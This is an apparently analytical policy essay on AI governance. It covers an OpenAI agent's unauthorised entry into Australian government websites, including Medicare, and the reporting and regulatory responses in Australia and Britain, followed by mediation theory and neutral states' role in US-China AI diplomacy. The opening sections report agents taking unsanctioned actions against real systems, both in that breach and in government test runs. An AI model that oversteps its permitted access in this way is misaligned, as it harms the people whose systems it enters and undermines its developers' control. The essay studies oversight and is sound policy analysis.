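OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox that receives security tips from the public. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, without mentioning the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had.

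The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia first rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for its minister said the incident had no regulatory implications. On 19 September, someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, which Australia had launched early that year. It hadn't. The staffer suggested telling the institute on the Monday "as we will get asked when they were advised". Australia had technical experts on AI but no procedure for alerting them to a rogue agent.

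### Who had to report it, and who found out

OpenAI had no general duty to notify Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only to European authorities.

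It's also unclear whether stricter foreign laws would have covered a breach this small. California's law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which are aimed at severe harm. A comparison of the Californian and EU systems, summarized by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither requires reports of near misses or adds up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. An agent could therefore enter several government websites, take nothing very sensitive, and trigger no reporting duty under either system.

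OpenAI, rather than any government, discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs for cases in which its models had misbehaved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at a hearing in Sydney that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

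The British AI Security Institute had more success finding such behaviour, but only in tests it ran itself. In a report that summer, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people, in 10 of 122 test runs. This rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because evaluators give models unusually hard tasks and often remove safeguards. But the institute had the logs, knew what it had allowed the agents to do, and published the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for the run that reached Medicare.

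The institute's report also shows that government testing can put outsiders at risk, so a reporting law should probably cover state testers as well as companies.

### What Australia did next

Albanese disclosed the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, and that an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Australia had signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control two days after his office learned of the breach, but nothing shows that the breach influenced the decision to sign.

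In October, Kwon flew in from the United States to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. He admitted that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and said it had learned to notify people even when it had only some of the facts. OpenAI had therefore changed its stated policy after pressure from a state outside the major blocs. But it had disclosed six other incidents before Albanese went public, and staff in Canberra had already read that it would publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve. Australian anger may have changed how OpenAI contacts governments, but it probably didn't cause the company to start disclosing incidents.

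OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report. According to LBC, Kwon said the law could supply a standard "so we are not making all these decisions". The companies had other reasons to be agreeable. Each has agreed to be the main customer of a large planned data centre in Australia that still awaits clearance. Both had also asked for exemptions from Australian copyright law, which the government refused.

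On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Australia will require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but there is no law yet and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Ministers quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* said a new regulator could impose significant penalties. They also said companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks, and maintain security controls during development and after release.

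If parliament passes this legislation, Australia will have binding duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found such duties almost nowhere outside the EU. The government was already preparing AI legislation before the breach, but the breach seems to have made the plans stricter.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, which is surprising because Australia prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The point remains untested, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecutor might also struggle to prove intent when software acted against the company's wishes. The government is therefore considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct.

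### Britain's plans for incident reporting

British ministers moved in the same direction, though Britain had not suffered a comparable breach. In August, Narayan said only that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 12 October he announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, and said they would include identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

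Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She also warned, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that a reporting duty might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services.

As introduced in 2025, the British bill would require organisations within its scope to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and to send a report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). In the Medicare case, Services Australia wasn't aware of the breach for twelve weeks, so requiring the victim to report would have had no effect during that time. The same 24-hour deadline for OpenAI would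 have brought the warning forward by four weeks, from 10 September to 13 August, but it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before the company had documented the breach.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith considers it sweeping because the bill could cover a developer anywhere in the world as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions.

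Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too narrow. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but companies would still report near misses voluntarily, if at all. He adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has something to gain from stricter rules. The two criticisms are compatible, because the clause could reach a very wide range of companies and still apply only after something has gone wrong.

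Peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted the kill switch on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

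### How the three approaches compare

| | Binding rules | Convening | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The state's own legislature, and in practice developers that could leave the market | Every government and company invited | The developer, and sometimes Washington |
| Speed | Usually years | Months | Weeks for a test, a year or more to build a team |
| Reach beyond the state's borders | Small, unless developers change the model everywhere | Wide, but without penalties | Wide when a developer repairs its safeguards |
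| What survives a change of government | A statute, until someone repeals it; a bill may lapse | Permanent bodies and published promises, but not the agenda | Staff and methods, if the new government keeps paying |
| Best documented effect | No frontier model changed by a safety law; local changes under privacy law | Several companies published safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline | Anthropic and OpenAI credit government testers with specific repairs |

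The evidence for changing what developers do is strongest for expertise, weaker for convening, and weakest for rules, though rules have had the least chance to have an effect. The British institute has also outlasted Sunak's Conservative government, which created it, and Burnham's Labour government has increased its budget.

Each approach depends on the others, so the ranking is less useful than it looks. A reporting law, for example, depends on outsiders being able to discover incidents that companies conceal. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a concealed incident, the fine for concealment must exceed $100 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If good testers and network monitoring raise the chance to 50%, a fine just above $10 million is enough. Australia's plan to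 give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time would also help by lowering the cost of reporting.

Expertise needs rules for a different reason. The fixes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe happened because both companies chose to give testers access. A law could make that access a condition of sale. It could also require officials to refer incidents to people who understand them, which Services Australia didn't do for nine days.

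Incidents cross borders, so a reporting law in one country protects others only if governments agree to pass the warnings on. According to Telecompaper, the British government wants to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. That would include Australia and Canada but leave out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which all work with Britain in the international testing network. Governments could negotiate wider sharing at a summit, but they would still need laws to obtain the reports.

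## Why rivals might accept a neutral state, in theory and in earlier diplomacy

Britain plans to share AI incident reports only with allies and close European partners, so China would not receive a warning about an escaped agent that way. Rivals who want to exchange warnings or agree on limits can talk directly or go through a third state. In other fields, they have often chosen a third party. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) cites a count in which outsiders mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996. Whether a mediator has to be neutral depends on what "neutral" means and on what the rivals want the mediator to do.

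### Three ways of not taking sides

Switzerland's neutrality is a legal status that carries duties. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, warring states may not move troops or munitions across a neutral country, and the neutral country must stop them if they try. It may let private companies sell arms to either side and doesn't have to cut either side off from its telegraph cables, but if it restricts arms sales, it must treat both sides alike. A permanently neutral state also stays out of military alliances in peacetime, because it couldn't keep its promises to an ally and stay neutral in a war.

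These duties concern war and don't cover chip export controls or a dispute over AI testing, so the Swiss government could side with Washington on both without breaking them. In a technological rivalry, Beijing can therefore rely only on Swiss policy, which is easier to change than a legal status.

India's non-alignment began as a refusal to join either camp in the Cold War. It never required India to be impartial, and in 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. But India's independence made it useful in 1953, when it chaired the commission that took custody of Korean War prisoners who refused to go home, a job that needed the consent of both sides.

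Singapore tries to have good relations with everyone. It lets the US Navy use its facilities, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, so it is not neutral in the Swiss or the Indian sense. Even so, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un agreed to meet there in 2018, and Singapore paid about S$16 million towards the costs.

### Four services

A third state can offer rivals a venue, carry their messages, draft proposals, or check whether they keep an agreement.

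A host needs to keep both delegations safe, admit everyone they want to bring, and avoid making either look like a supplicant, and it can do all of this without having an opinion on the dispute.

Carrying messages can be almost as simple. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and the two governments exchanged messages through its embassy after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. The Swiss had to deliver the words accurately. A mediator has a harder job when it also gives its own view of what the other side will do, because the listener must then decide whether to believe it.

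A draft from a third state lets each rival accept a compromise without accepting the other's proposal. Leaders can also blame the third state for the compromise. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) cites earlier research showing that combatants are more willing to accept mediation when a settlement requires unpopular concessions.

Checking compliance is the most demanding role a neutral state can take on. The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in 1953 set up a commission of four "neutral nations", defined as countries that had sent no combat forces. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's inspectors were supposed to watch ports for new weapons. In 1956 the American-led command suspended their work in the South, complaining that the North was evading inspection.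 Both sides had accepted the inspectors, but the inspectors had no power to make either side cooperate.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) uses a mathematical model to argue that a mediator should not be impartial when doing one common task, persuading a government to make a concession by warning that its opponent will otherwise fight.

In a simplified example, country A holds a territory worth 100 points to it, and country B demands a share. If A concedes, it keeps 55 points. If A refuses, it keeps all 100 if B is bluffing, but ends up with 20 if B fights. A thinks B is equally likely to be bluffing or to fight, so refusing is worth 60 points on average. A therefore refuses, which leads to war half the time.

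Now suppose a mediator has evidence about B's intentions that is right 80% of the time. The table shows what A should do if it knows the evidence.

| Evidence | Value of refusing | Value of conceding | A's better choice | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | Refuse | 50% |
| B will fight | 36 | 55 | Concede | 0% |
| B is bluffing | 84 | 55 | Refuse | 20% |

The evidence will point each way half the time, so if A believed an honest mediator, the overall risk of war would fall from 50% to 10%.

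But a mediator who only wants peace has a reason to lie when its evidence suggests that B is bluffing. If it tells the truth, A refuses and there is a 20% risk of war, whereas if it claims that B will fight, A concedes and there is no risk. The mediator will therefore claim that B will fight whatever its evidence. A can work this out, so it ignores the mediator and refuses, and the risk of war returns to 50%. A mediator who favours B has the same problem, since it wants A to concede regardless.

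A mediator who shares A's interests would tell A when B was bluffing, because A would then expect 84 points instead of 55. So when this mediator warns that B will fight, A can believe it.

In Kydd's full model, where the parties can divide the prize in any proportion, a mediator needs more than a little sympathy for the listener to be believed. With the numbers in his illustrations, and if conflict would be as bad for the mediator as for the listener, the mediator must care at least 78% as much as the listener about how the prize is divided. Above about 138%, the mediator is so partisan that it would urge the listener to hold out when conceding was wiser.

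Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side. He also mentions a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the invasion threat mattered little, so this case supports his argument less clearly than the first.

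If the model is right, Switzerland would be a poor choice for convincing Beijing that Washington was serious about a threat. A government close to Beijing would do better, provided it knew what Washington intended.

That proviso matters because Kydd assumes that the mediator already has its evidence. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if everything the mediator knows comes from the two parties. A country that is bluffing has an incentive to bluff to the mediator too, if it expects the mediator to pass the claim on and be believed. It might tell the truth to a mediator whom nobody believes, but then the information doesn't help. Fey and Ramsay prove that in this situation no mediator, biased or neutral, can achieve anything that the parties couldn't achieve by talking to each other.

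A mediator can help if it has its own sources of information. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments evidence from US intelligence and war games that neither would gain from fighting. In Fey and Ramsay's reanalysis of data on past disputes, passing information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended unless the mediator had an outside source. Their proof assumes that the parties can already talk, so it doesn't rule out a role for intermediaries like the Swiss embassy in Tehran, which carries messages between the US and Iran.

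Very few states know anything about American or Chinese AI laboratories that the two governments don't already know. Britain, which has tested many frontier models, may be an exception on some technical questions, although it is an American ally. Expertise probably matters more than neutrality for providing this kind of information.

### Vouching for the other side

Under an agreement on AI, the United States and China would also each need to know whether the other will keep its word, which is a separate question from whether it is willing to fight. Each might be willing to hold back a dangerous system if the other did the same, but fear that the other would agree and then secretly carry on.

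Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, modelled this problem and got nearly the reverse of his earlier result. A mediator's assurance that the other side is trustworthy is credible only if the mediator would sometimes say that it isn't. A mediator who wants an agreement no matter what will vouch for a side that plans to cheat, and so will a mediator who favours that side. A credible mediator therefore prefers no agreement to one that either side exploits.

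Kydd (2006) concludes that a trust-building mediator should care about the issue, want a moderate outcome, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A mediator that expects to be asked again also has a reason to be honest, which can make up for limited bias or indifference.

By this standard, many non-bloc states are well placed to vouch for an AI agreement. They would suffer if either power gained a decisive lead by cheating, so they have a reason to report violations by either. A state that mainly wants the prestige of hosting a successful summit is a worse candidate, because it has an interest in reporting no problems.

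### What tests of bias have found

Studies of real mediation disagree, partly because they define bias differently. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if it doesn't care how the dispute is settled. Another theorist calls a mediator neutral if it prefers an outcome somewhere between the two sides' positions. Kydd points out that this second kind of mediator may be credible without contradicting his own result.

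In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) summarises his studies of civil wars. Between 1989 and 2003, mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. Governments fear that rebels will misuse the recognition a deal gives them, and rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator who favours the government. Biased mediators also produced more agreements with power-sharing and outside security guarantees, which earlier research had linked to lasting peace. Mediators who favoured the government also tended to secure an amnesty for it, which may have made peace easier at the expense of the war's victims.

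Menninga studied teams of mediators in civil wars. Almost half of the mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, and an agreement was more likely when each side had a friend on the team. This held only for small teams, perhaps because large ones send mixed messages.

Other research favours impartiality. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the mediators most likely to succeed seldom step in. If so, comparing the success rates of those who did step in could mislead, because it leaves out those who did not. Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, studied disputes over rivers, seas and territory. Biased outsiders were more likely to provide unobtrusive help such as good offices, while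 disputants were more likely to use unbiased ones for arbitration, where the outsider decides the case. Unbiased outsiders were more effective overall because they were given the roles most likely to settle disputes.

None of this research was about two superpowers. Svensson's explanation depends on one party being a recognised government and the other a rebel group, which doesn't describe the United States and China. Gent and Shannon's finding may be the better guide because they studied disputes between states. It suggests that the value of neutrality depends on which service the neutral state provides.

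### Which services the theory reaches

Kydd's first argument is about a mediator's opinion of how determined the other side is. He says that mediators also make proposals and shape the agenda, and that his model leaves this out. A delegation can use a conference room in Geneva without believing anything the Swiss say about its opponent. It can also judge a draft by reading it, whatever the drafter's motives, although it may suspect a trap in a rival's draft and read one from a neutral state more generously.

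When a third party checks compliance, its preferences hardly matter if both sides receive an instrument's raw data and can analyse it themselves. They matter much more if an inspector sees something that the other side can't. An inspector who badly wants the agreement to survive may be tempted to overlook a violation, which is the problem in Kydd's work on trust. AI evaluations could easily put an inspector in this position, because neither power is likely to let the other examine its unreleased models.

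### Vienna and Helsinki

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Norway's prime minister cites as a model for AI, opened in 1957 and made Vienna its headquarters. Austria had declared itself permanently neutral only two years earlier, after the four powers occupying it agreed to leave. Vienna gave American and Soviet officials a place to work that belonged to neither camp. That was useful, but Austria didn't bring the superpowers together, since both already wanted to promote civilian nuclear power and limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The agency's right to inspect comes from treaties, not from Austria's neutrality.

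Coming from a neutral country didn't guarantee acceptance either. The Soviet Union opposed Sigvard Eklund, a Swede, when he became director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1961. He gained Soviet support during his twenty years in the post, and another Swede, Hans Blix, succeeded him.

The neutral and non-aligned states did more at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Finland offered to host it in 1969, and 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed its Final Act in Helsinki in August 1975. Every decision needed consensus. Diplomats from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia and several smaller countries chaired informal groups, combined rival drafts and proposed compromises.

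In the summer of 1974, neutral and non-aligned states helped assemble a package that broke a deadlock. Western governments wanted commitments on contacts between people across the Iron Curtain, while the Soviet Union wanted a reference to each state's right to make its own laws. The package put these provisions in separate parts of the text, so neither side had to concede first. A later meeting in Madrid nearly collapsed after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, but a revised draft from the same group became the basis of the final document in 1983.

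A NATO country could have written the same sentences, but the Soviet Union would have treated them as a NATO position. The neutrals therefore made a real contribution, but it was to a bargain that both blocs wanted. The Soviet Union accepted language on human rights to get recognition of Europe's postwar borders. The neutrals had less success with their own ideas. Switzerland proposed a system for compulsory dispute settlement and got little more than further meetings of experts.

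### The seismologists

Governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests had to be able to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1976 Sweden proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Experts from both sides of the Cold War joined. Under its mandate, the group could address only technical questions and could not judge whether a monitoring system would be good enough for a treaty, which made it easier for governments that opposed a ban to take part.

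The experts agreed on how stations should record and exchange data, then ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. When negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in 1994, the design had already been through two trials. The 1996 treaty provides for a global monitoring system with 170 seismic stations and other sensors. The treaty isn't in force because several nuclear states, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it, but most of the network operates and has detected North Korea's tests.

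Sweden's neutrality probably helped the proposal get a hearing. However, Norway, a NATO member, supplied the group's scientific secretary and one of the world's best seismic observatories. Other governments could compare Norwegian readings with their own, so they didn't have to trust a US ally's data without checking it.

This is the most encouraging precedent for a small state with good scientists, but AI would be harder to check from abroad. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that instruments in other countries can detect. Training a dangerous model leaves no comparably clear signal, so an inspector would probably need access to data centres, company records or the model itself. Both powers would then worry about secrets leaking, and they might care more about who the inspector was.

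### Oslo

Norway's best-known diplomatic success also came while it was in NATO. From January 1993, Norwegian researchers and diplomats hosted secret talks between Israelis and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The first Israeli participants were academics, so their government could deny involvement. The Norwegians provided houses for the talks, passed messages between meetings and kept the talks out of the press. Foreign minister Johan Jørgen Holst relayed the final changes by telephone in August, and the two sides signed their agreement in Washington in September.

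Norway belonged to one of the Cold War blocs, but it was neutral in the sense that mattered for mediating the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It wasn't a party to the conflict, and it had good relations with both the Israeli Labour Party and the PLO. Kydd quotes the scholar Herbert Kelman's view that unofficial mediation helped the two sides develop "a degree of working trust", which let them cooperate for a while.

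Svensson compares Oslo with Swedish mediation in the late 1980s. Sweden mediated between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and helped turn the United States from a backer of one side into a peacemaker. Many observers, he says, now consider this the more lasting achievement. He also describes how Norway lost its reputation for even-handedness in Sri Lanka. When Norway helped the Tamil Tigers, the weaker party, take part in the peace process, many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that it was on the rebels' side.

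### What Switzerland lost

In February 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to governments, including Iran's. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993 and later benefited from it.

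The Crypto AG affair looked disastrous for a country that offered to carry confidential messages. Iran had been using the compromised machines while Switzerland represented American interests in Tehran. Yet Switzerland kept that role, and in June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva. No government is publicly known to have refused a Swiss service because of Crypto AG. This may be partly because the Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines. Other governments may have become more cautious without announcing it.

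Russia stopped accepting Switzerland as neutral in 2022, after the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions four days into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government argued that this was compatible with neutrality, since the Hague rules don't forbid economic sanctions, and it continued to block other countries from sending Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. That summer, UN-backed talks on Syria's constitution in Geneva stopped after Russia objected to the venue. In August, Russia said that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, although Ukraine had agreed.

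Russia did let Switzerland keep an earlier role, representing Russian interests in Georgia and Georgian interests in Russia. It also accepted Turkey as a mediator for the July 2022 agreement on Ukrainian grain exports. Turkey belongs to NATO and had sold Ukraine armed drones, but it hadn't joined the sanctions against Russia. Russia evidently cared more about what a state had done to it than about whether that state was legally neutral.

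Switzerland kept its standing with China. It chose not to adopt the EU's sanctions over human rights in Xinjiang, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva when they negotiated a truce in their tariff war in May 2025.

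## How neutral and allied states have fared in AI diplomacy

After their tariff talks in Geneva, American and Chinese negotiators met four more times in 2025, in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. China sent delegations to Britain, Sweden and Spain even though all three belong to NATO. Since China doesn't insist on neutral ground for important talks, a neutral state needs to offer more than a venue for its neutrality to matter much in AI diplomacy.

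If neutrality gives a state standing, the United States and China should both take part more readily when the host is neutral, and should agree to more when they do. It is easy to check whether they attended, but harder to judge how much they agreed to, because a host can get both to sign by asking for very little.

### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people attended the meeting of AI safety researchers that Singapore's government hosted on 26 April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI. They came from 11 countries and included officials, company staff and academics. The four American developers already mentioned sent people, as did xAI, MIT and Stanford. Chinese participants came from institutions including Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, helped plan the meeting. The best-known Chinese participants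 were academics, whereas the Americans included people from most of the leading companies.

The document they produced, the Singapore Consensus, sorts research on AI safety into three areas, which two of its hosts' officials describe in *Strengthening global AI safety*:

1. Risk assessment means working out how severe and how likely a harm is. Researchers need ways to measure what AI systems do, measurements precise enough for someone else to repeat, and tools that let outside auditors check the results.
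2. Development means building a system that is safe to begin with. Engineers specify how it should behave, design it to behave that way, and then verify that it does.
3. Control means managing a system once it is running. This covers monitoring it, intervening when it goes wrong, watching the wider set of systems it interacts with, and preparing society for the changes AI brings.

Each of the three groups would respond differently to the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The first would estimate how often such an agent breaks into systems without permission. The second would try to build an agent that gives up when it can't get the data lawfully. The third would try to detect the break-in and stop it within minutes, whereas OpenAI took weeks to document it.

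The hosts present these as the shared priorities of experts, and the document commits no government or company to anything. A professor in Beijing can agree that outside audits need better tools without China agreeing to an audit. The participants dealt only with research, which let them avoid questions their governments disagree on, such as who should test whose models and what should happen to a model that fails. The Consensus is therefore good evidence that American and Chinese experts see the technical problem similarly, but very weak evidence of what either government would accept.

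The hosts call the Consensus a "living document" and invite comments on it. They mention no fund for the research in their account of the meeting, so the Consensus's influence depends mostly on whether laboratories and existing funders follow it. Most of the topics were already on safety researchers' agenda, so any effect on their work is hard to detect.

Singapore's neutrality probably wasn't necessary for a meeting of this kind. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a private series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Singapore was also a convenient location because ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was in the city that week and many of the researchers would have been there anyway. Singapore contributed a government willing to organise the event, and American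 companies trusted the country enough to send staff.

Singapore has since made a more ambitious attempt. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, as the 1992 convention on climate change did. Balakrishnan thought that it was too late to ask the United States and China for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help.

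The proposal tests neutrality better than the Consensus did, because states themselves would have to sign it. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI.) He objects to international rules as such, so his objection applies to a neutral country's draft as much as to an ally's.

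### Britain and India as hosts

The AI summits and the meetings on military AI allow a rough comparison of allied and neutral hosts. Countries that have a defence treaty with the United States hosted six of them: the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the military meetings in the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. The United States and China both endorsed the main text at two of the six, Bletchley and The Hague. India, the only non-allied host in either series, held its summit in 2026, and both powers endorsed the declaration.

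India's one success in one attempt proves little, because a host with the allied countries' record of two in six would also have had a one-in-three chance of getting both signatures. The texts also differed, since Bletchley's recognised serious dangers in the most capable models and New Delhi's was about access and development. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. India still obtained an American signature, but on a text compatible with that view.

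Britain's experience also shows that an ally may be able to bring China into a discussion of AI's dangers but not into a plan for dealing with them. China took part in the first day at Bletchley, when ministers discussed the risks in general. On the second day, Sunak gathered a smaller group of like-minded governments that did not include China. This group agreed with the leading developers that states should help to test new models before release.

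India would have had less reason to divide its guests in this way, though it also had no model-testing plan that would have required doing so. India wasn't fully neutral either. During the summit, on 20 February 2026, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to chips and data centres. China still endorsed the summit's declaration, so Beijing evidently doesn't require a host to stay out of American economic groupings, at least when the declaration commits China to so little.

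### Switzerland prepares for 2027

American and Chinese officials held their countries' first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks but published no joint statement. Six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Peru, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have contributed to that affirmation, but Switzerland is not known to have done more than provide the location.

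The Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 gives Switzerland a much larger role. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the federal communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups will be able to discuss the subjects beforehand at a series of events called Road to Geneva. The government says it has left room in the agenda for new developments.

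Leaving the agenda open should help to attract both great powers, but Switzerland may arrive in June without a proposal that would be embarrassing to reject. France and India each held a summit that succeeded by the host's standards but included little about dangerous models, and the theme of "innovation and trust" is broad enough to allow a third. The drafts that Swiss officials circulate in the spring will largely determine whether Geneva produces more.

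Switzerland has put the scientist Fabiola Gianotti in charge of the summit's outside relations. She directed CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. BAKOM expects her to recruit senior participants and encourage initiatives that could become results of the summit. Switzerland is only one of CERN's member states, but the laboratory gives Geneva a reputation for running large scientific projects across borders. If American and Chinese researchers respond to her, that reputation may be a bigger reason than the 1815 treaty recognizing Swiss neutrality.

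Switzerland doesn't seem to have joined the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control since its launch, or to have publicly explained why not. It may understandably have wanted to stay acceptable to both the United States and China as a host. Abstaining was still a choice about how to host that neutrality didn't require, since Singapore, Kenya and the Emirates all signed and neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have held it against them.

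### Pressure to choose sides

The United Arab Emirates has had to choose between American and Chinese hardware. Its main AI company, G42, used a lot of Chinese equipment until American officials objected. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company couldn't work with both sides and would phase out the Chinese hardware. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the American government. In November 2025, the United States approved selling G42 the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

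The Emirates got what they wanted from this. But because they depend on American approval, they would struggle to persuade Beijing that they could check American compliance with an AI agreement. Taking sides over AI hasn't stopped them from hosting talks on other disputes. In January 2026, after G42 had committed itself to American hardware, American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi to discuss the war in Ukraine.

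American chip controls now put similar pressure on any country that rents out computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent time, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A company in Singapore or Abu Dhabi that wants to keep buying those chips will have to identify its customers and turn some away, and its government may have to help.

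In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Its ministers said Singapore had no duty to enforce another country's export controls, but would not let companies use deception to evade them through Singapore. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit for exports of American AI chips. Both governments acted under their own laws and kept good relations with Beijing. But each new American rule makes it harder for them to stay neutral, because enforcing it looks like siding with Washington and ignoring it puts their supply of chips at risk.

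Joining a supply-chain group requires a more public commitment. Singapore was among the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and the Emirates followed in January. With India, three of the states usually thought of as standing between the powers had joined the American-led group by the end of February 2026. The United States has since signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement by a reporter on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

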